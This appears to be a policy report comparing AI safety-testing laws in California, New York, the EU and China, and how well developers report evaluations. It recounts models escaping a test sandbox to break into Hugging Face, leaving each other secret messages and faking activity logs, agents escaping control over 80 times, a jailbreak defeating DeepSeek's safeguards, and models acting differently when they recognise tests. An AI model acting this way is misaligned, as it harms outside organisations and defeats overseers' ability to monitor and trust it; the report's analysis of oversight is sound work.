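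Legislators chose this approach knowingly. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Similarly, companies must report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the law sets no minimum.

Stricter proposals in California had failed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading companies' safety practices, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

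Companies also partly decide what SB 53 requires of them. The law requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer can also drop an inconvenient test by changing its framework, and it has up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. A court might still hold the developer to the version that was public at the time. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company has followed its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

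### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version replaces the original's safety plan with the same framework and transparency report that California requires, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, so the act is unlikely to lead to many new tests by itself.

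The two laws differ more in how the state supervises developers. New York is creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, with broad power to write rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power covers the content of frameworks, New York could ask for more detail about testing without passing another law. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes. AI Law Wiki, a reference site, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

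Illinois had passed its own version, SB 315, by the summer of 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three states define a reportable incident identically, so any gap in California's definition is also in the other two laws.

By the latest accounts, federal attempts to override state AI laws had not succeeded. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta*). That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Jones Walker). An executive order can direct federal agencies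 to challenge a state law but cannot repeal one. Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What companies did after the law took effect

The best evidence that SB 53 changed anything is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with the law. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, found that the document had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first appeared just before the law took effect. The framework commits Anthropic to publishing a list of changes with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and the wording of this promise is almost the same as the statute's. The dates and wording make it very likely that Anthropic made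 the promise because of the law.

The document is less useful to outsiders than it could be because they can't check its list of changes against the three earlier versions, which Anthropic has withdrawn. SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions online or to itemise each change, and Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions often omit material changes.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither company's document shows that the company added a test because of SB 53.

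No large developer is publicly known to have published its first safety framework because of SB 53. Legislators acknowledged in the law's text that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently enough. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and other companies promised theirs at the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the law passed.

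System cards are also weak evidence that SB 53 has had an effect. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes outside testers and their results, as the law requires large developers to do in their reports, but so did its card for GPT-4o two years earlier. The law may have made companies less likely to publish cards late, though Google was already publishing them on the day of release by November 2025, after the law passed but before it took effect.

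The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. In one respect SB 53 worked as it should, because an outsider compared what a company did with what it had promised and could point to a legal penalty. But the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

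### A serious incident that companies didn't have to report

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion arguably did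 not apply, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not trying to get them to deceive it.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had testified, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This strengthens the case that there was deception. The condition on catastrophic risk is still hard to meet, because the break-in caused no physical injury and limited financial damage. The statute requires more than a warning, although someone could argue that a group of models attacking an outside company is exactly the kind of warning a state should hear about.

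Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law requires a company to report an incident only once it has established that the incident involved both deception and greater risk, but a state often needs the report to find that out. They would instead require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety measures. The reports are so short that a broader duty would burden companies little.

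OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked in August for SB 53 to be strengthened. The Next Web reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. With the legislative session almost over, it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. The state's yearly review is narrower. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large developer", but the review does not cover the definition of an incident.

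Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) discuss these problems, among others, in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. They identify three early choices that will affect the law for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They are sympathetic to the law's approach, and Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 state report that first set it out.

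### California sued OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its models got out of control during testing. The lawsuit does not appear to rely on SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* both describe two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, but neither article mentions such a breach.

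California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its models enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint cites a figure that OpenAI itself gave to state lawyers: in its tests, autonomous agents had got out of its control more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

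The older laws may have suited the case better. To win under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, failed to make a required report, or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The Unfair Competition Law has no such definition. It carries penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking for court orders and for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. A court order could directly change how OpenAI secures its tests, whereas SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty.

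### Should companies design their own tests?

The first argument for SB 53's approach is that legislators know less about testing AI than the companies do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Newsom's request, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they do and others can check it. It also noted that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. A test written into law could easily measure the wrong thing, and it would soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, had its test with an off-limits target ready within about two months of the Hugging Face incident, probably faster than a legislature could have prescribed one.

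A company that designs its own tests has an interest in passing them. Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a company must report only when it does a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for that assessment, the company has an incentive to do a less rigorous one or none at all. SB 53 is open to this objection because it requires a company to send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of risks from internal use. The law limits the problem by requiring the company to describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, but the description can be general.

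A law could require independent testing without prescribing the tests. For instance, it could give outside evaluators the right to examine a nearly final version of each model for a minimum number of days and let them choose what to look for. That would address the main limit on Apollo's work with GPT-6 Astra, which lasted three days. Outsiders would also depend less on a company's goodwill. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack but restricted them to an 18-day period, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

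In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that OpenAI supported bills of both kinds. Neither law is described as requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor. They make it easier for a later law to do so, because a state has to decide who counts as an independent auditor before it can sensibly require independent audits.

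### The hiring audits that few employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a testing law can fall short even when it prescribes both a test and an independent tester. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law sets no minimum ratio.

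Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these audits. They found 18 audits (about 5% of employers) and 13 of the notices employers must give job applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to publish or explain that conclusion. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation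 that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers' discretion may also have affected which results the public saw. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Perhaps most hiring tools are that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

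Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The city's telephone helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

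Frontier developers have less room than employers to exempt themselves. SB 53 applies to them based on computation and revenue, and there are few enough of them for an attorney general to watch each one. But they still decide, without having to tell the public, whether an incident qualifies for a report and whether a modified model needs a new report. If California receives no incident reports in a year, outsiders won't know whether there were no incidents or developers decided that none qualified. The students who found no audit on an employer's website faced the same kind of uncertainty. The law's whistleblower protections may help, because employees have information that job applicants and the public lack. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports.

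## What have testing duties in Europe and China changed?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale dangers. China requires many public AI services to pass a safety assessment before launch, with set numbers of questions and required pass rates. The European rules have changed what companies document and what officials learn, but there is little public evidence yet that they have changed the tests themselves. In 2026, one company that signed the EU's code of practice gave an outside tester only three days. China's rules prescribe a test, but it mainly measures whether a model produces prohibited content, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

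### Which models the AI Act covers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Systemic risks are those that come from the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The 2023 order never required American developers to run tests.

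The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 order and in California's SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that its larger model should not count. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the European threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

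6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained on the same data would need a trillion parameters to cross the American compute threshold. The EU AI Act also has no revenue test like the one in SB 53. Developers who release their weights under an open licence still have to evaluate models with systemic risk.

The duties arrive in stages, and EU lawmakers have postponed some of them:

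| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | evaluation duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission can investigate developers, demand access to models and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | separate rules begin for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | the high-risk rules extend to AI built into regulated products |

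The 2027 deadline for older models comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the two postponed dates come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

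### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

"State of the art" is vague, so the EU asked independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the European market, and lighter tests at chosen points during development. Every assessment must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

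Several of the Code's terms address weaknesses in earlier testing. Evaluators must try at least as hard as people who might misuse a model to draw out its dangerous abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. In April 2025 OpenAI had defended testing without fine-tuning by pointing out that no agreed standard required it. Three months later the Code listed fine-tuning among its examples of suitable techniques.

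Evaluators must also get adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineering help to find software bugs that lower a model's score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most risks and testing methods, not as a fixed minimum.

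Independent external evaluators must also test the model on the same terms, unless the company looked early for qualified evaluators (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. To meet the second exception, the model must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exception spares companies from repeating expensive tests on a cheaper, weaker model. But the existing model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out and was never tested to its standard, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable.

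The Code also connects test results to release, which the White House commitments of July 2023 did not do. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It chooses its own criteria but has to justify them to the regulator.

### A report for the regulator

A signatory must send a "model report" to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives all evaluation results relevant to understanding them, and describes how it ran each test and what access its evaluators had. The company also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would let an official notice, for instance, that a model had scored badly on a biology test only because it refused to answer.

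The company can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. It must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends a shorter version with its reasons for going ahead.

Officials therefore learn much more than they did under the 2023 order, but usually not early enough to ask for another test before release. The public may learn very little, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. SB 53 makes publication a general duty for large developers but requires less detail.

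The same applies to safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons. The Code requires companies to produce such a list for every update, but they have to give it only to the AI Office.

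### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and the Commission's current list has none of the leading Chinese developers.

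A company that refuses to sign, whether Meta or a Chinese developer, must still comply with the Act if it offers a covered model in Europe. But its testing is harder to judge, because it hasn't committed to a specific number of days or a specific kind of outside evaluation.

Seven of the 13 companies in the December 2025 transparency index had signed the whole Code. Three of those seven (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only one of the other six, AI21 Labs, did the same. This is weak evidence that signing made a difference, because Anthropic and OpenAI already published such results before the Code existed, and companies that test openly have less to lose by signing.

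Release dates also make some results hard to interpret. In *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' practices with the Code's terms on outside evaluators. Four of the eight models it used came out before the duties began: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4 and DeepSeek's R1. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 4 into compliance, so a poor result for it would not yet show that Meta is ignoring the law.

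### Has testing changed in response?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess in detail how new legal requirements, including the EU's, would affect the way companies manage risk. They also found that most risk management efforts were still voluntary, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Ten months later there is more evidence, but most of it concerns documents and contact with officials.

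The clearest sign of the Code's influence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which the company wrote partly to explain how its practices fit the Code. The research group METR (2025) released a template that any company can use to write a framework that follows the Code, and the Future of Life Institute used the Code's terms to assess even companies that never signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide, which is plausible because developers generally sell the same model everywhere.

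The length of outside tests is the best public check on whether companies follow the Code, and the evidence is discouraging. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025 and released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Apollo Research had three days with the model, while the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. This does not prove a breach, because the Code gives that figure only as an example, and OpenAI's own staff and other outside evaluators may have had longer. But Apollo gave the lack of time as one reason its results were inconclusive, so three days seems inadequate.

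OpenAI dropped its pre-release tests for persuasion in April 2025, then signed a code that requires every signatory to evaluate four dangers, including harmful manipulation. Manipulation is not one of the formal risk categories in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI may have evaluated it and reported the results only to the AI Office. If so, the code has restored a type of test that the company had dropped, but the public can't see the results.

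No developer appears to have publicly blamed the evaluation duty for delaying or withholding a model in Europe. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions of recent models were available in Europe.

### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. It held "technical compliance dialogues" meant to improve how companies assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission gives no example of a test that a company added or changed as a result. The Commission plans to continue the dialogues and use its new powers where the dialogues are not enough.

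The incidents of July 2026 gave it an early reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before the public that their models had broken into outside systems, according to officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Under the Code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. That category is much broader than California's, which did not lead to a report of the Hugging Face attack. However, the article describes the briefings as voluntary, so they can't be attributed entirely to the Code.

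The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

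The AI Office sent a second set of questions to more than 30 companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the companies, some of them Chinese, replied about their safety and security measures. Mondaq reports, more specifically and probably more accurately, that these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and that the AI Office asked about that and about copyright. If Mondaq is right, only the first set has much to do with evaluation.

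Even that set is a real change, because a developer now has to explain its use of outside evaluators to an authority that can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. If that guidance made the 20 business days a firm expectation, it would address the biggest weakness in recent outside testing.

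In September a Commission spokesman warned that officials could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Code supports a broad reading, because it calls for companies to manage risks throughout development, not only after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered its own test of a model.

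OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors came less than three months after the AI Office asked about external evaluation. OpenAI credited the White House accord, and nothing in the public record connects the agreements to the AI Office's questions, though pressure from the EU may have contributed.

### How China's test works

China's interim measures of August 2023 require a security assessment and an official filing for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include many public chatbots. The measures did not specify how to carry out the assessment. A technical document published in early 2024, TC260-003, did so, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

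*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, requires companies to build their own bank of test questions, update it about once a month, and test the model on a random sample. Companies check the answers by hand, by keyword search, and with a classifier. The test applies to the model's direct output, so a company can't pass just by adding a filter that removes bad answers.

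| What the company tests | Question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | at least 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | 300 | no more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | not applicable | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
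| Training data, checked by software | not applicable | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |

If a company samples 1,000 answers, at least 900 must pass. On the refusal tests, the model must decline at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may decline at most 15 of 300 acceptable ones. The acceptable questions cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

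The company can do all this itself or hire an assessor. If it does the work itself, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report that goes to the authorities with the filing. The pass marks are somewhat flexible, because the company or assessor can conclude that a service only "partially" meets the requirements if the report includes the reasons and the company's planned response. The document does not set out when officials should reject such a report.

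A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced this document as the main reference. It keeps all the numbers in the table, but only the 90% pass rate for answers is in its main text. The question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The standard also states that the question banks must cover images, audio and video, as well as every language the service supports, and it adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone manipulate a model.

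### What a 90% pass rate measures

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in demanding uses such as medical information.

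A model can fail every question on one of these risks and still pass overall. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all of these would lose 2.5 percentage points, so it could also fail every question on two more risks of the same size and still score above 90% and pass. The separate refusal test doesn't necessarily catch this. If a risk has the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model is allowed to get 15 wrong.

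A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy or mildly offensive answers, but it would be far too high for instructions on making weapons. If someone asked for them in ten different ways, and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Neither TC260-003 nor the 2025 standard includes tests for dangerous capabilities like the tests in Western system cards. TC260-003 tells companies to "exercise caution" toward AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the risk of people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It gives no method, question bank or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard dropped the section that contained this warning.

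### How Chinese developers have responded

Chinese developers have a strong reason to run content tests, since the filing requirement means they need the report to launch. The requirement also gave them a reason to help write the tests. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined for the 2025 standard. The assessment reports go to the authorities, so there is little public evidence of how much testing the companies added. In a note to the English translation of the 2025 standard, its editors doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models.

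CAISI found that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests. That result is compatible with China's 95% refusal requirement, which sets no separate pass rate for disguised requests. A company can therefore prepare a model thoroughly for plainly worded questions and still leave it vulnerable to rephrased ones.

Testing for frontier risks depends mostly on companies' own choices. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges in December 2024, but only four companies in the 2025 transparency index published risk tests at release, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them. Expert opinion in China has since moved closer to the European approach. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to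 reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to or commented on the report, though it does not represent their companies' views. The report also found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

The AI Act could affect Chinese testing more directly. A Chinese developer that offers a large enough model in Europe has the same duty to evaluate it as OpenAI does, and the Commission can demand access to the model. No Chinese company is yet publicly known to have added a dangerous-capability test because of the Act.

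### A pass mark or a duty to assess

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | a public service that can shape opinion | a model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main concern | prohibited content, discrimination, other people's rights | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Who designs the test | the company, to fixed sizes and categories | the company, to the state of the art |
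| Who runs it | the company or a hired assessor | the company and, under the Code, usually an outside evaluator |
| What counts as acceptable | set pass and refusal rates | criteria the company sets and justifies |
| What officials receive | an assessment report with the filing, before launch | under the Code, a model report by the time of release |

A fixed pass mark is easier to enforce. An official can check whether 900 of 1,000 answers passed without being an expert on AI, and two companies' results are roughly comparable. The mark also sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise do nothing. But a company that writes its own questions can make them easy, and once it reaches 90% it has no regulatory reason to look for worse problems.

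The European approach suits dangers that nobody yet knows how to score. There is no agreed percentage at which a model becomes too helpful to a bioweapons expert, and a limit written in 2024 would probably have missed the ability of agents to coordinate an attack on another company. A duty to use the best available methods can keep up with such changes. But it also gives developers more discretion to choose the tests and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the regulator has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. The AI Office added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Office's first months of enforcement would determine whether companies treat the Code as a serious obligation. There is no public case yet of the Office rejecting a developer's judgement that a model was safe enough to release.

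## How good is the testing that companies report?

The leading AI developers report real tests, some of them demanding, but they usually leave out details readers need to judge the results. Their safety frameworks, which California's law and the EU's code of practice now call for, are even vaguer. When researchers scored 12 frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation, the best scored 34%. So far, rules and promises have led companies to publish more documents but have done less to help outsiders check the tests behind them.

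### What makes a test informative

Suppose a company reports that its new model does not help novices make biological weapons. The test behind that claim is informative if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the company state the threat, including who the novice is and which steps the model might help with?
- Does the score measure that threat? An exam on virology facts may say little about whether someone could do the laboratory work.
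- Did the testers try hard enough to draw out the model's ability, for instance by using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests?
- Did someone with no stake in the release design the test, or at least check it?
- Could a bad result have changed the company's decision?

A test that isn't independent can still warn the company's engineers of a problem, but it gives everyone else less reason to believe the result. Failing on the last question is worse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming becomes "performative" if a company has no process for fixing the problems it finds and checking that the fixes work.

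In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

### What three detailed system cards left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in the spring of 2025. The best-described test in the o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. For the best-described test in the other two reports, the figures were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies could not have followed the checklist, because it came out after their reports.

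None of the three reports fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities. The reports also didn't state what evidence would have proved their conclusions wrong, so a reader can't tell whether any plausible score would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Some omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better than they were but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had faced a harder format.)

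OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its older model o1. In that version of the test, the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, but the case shows how much a test's format can matter.

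For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, and four companies failed. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people cause harm, even though GPT-4's testers had made a rough comparison of this kind in 2023. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The experts relied mainly on what companies disclose, so they may have undervalued thorough unpublished testing.

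Outside testers sometimes report their testing conditions more clearly. SecureBio reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and that OpenAI had turned off the filter for biological content. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests, while its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. These details help readers judge how thorough the testing could have been and how far to trust each result.

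### Tests that models recognise

A full report of a test doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. A model that detects signs of an artificial situation may act more cautiously than it would in real use, which would make it look safer than it is.

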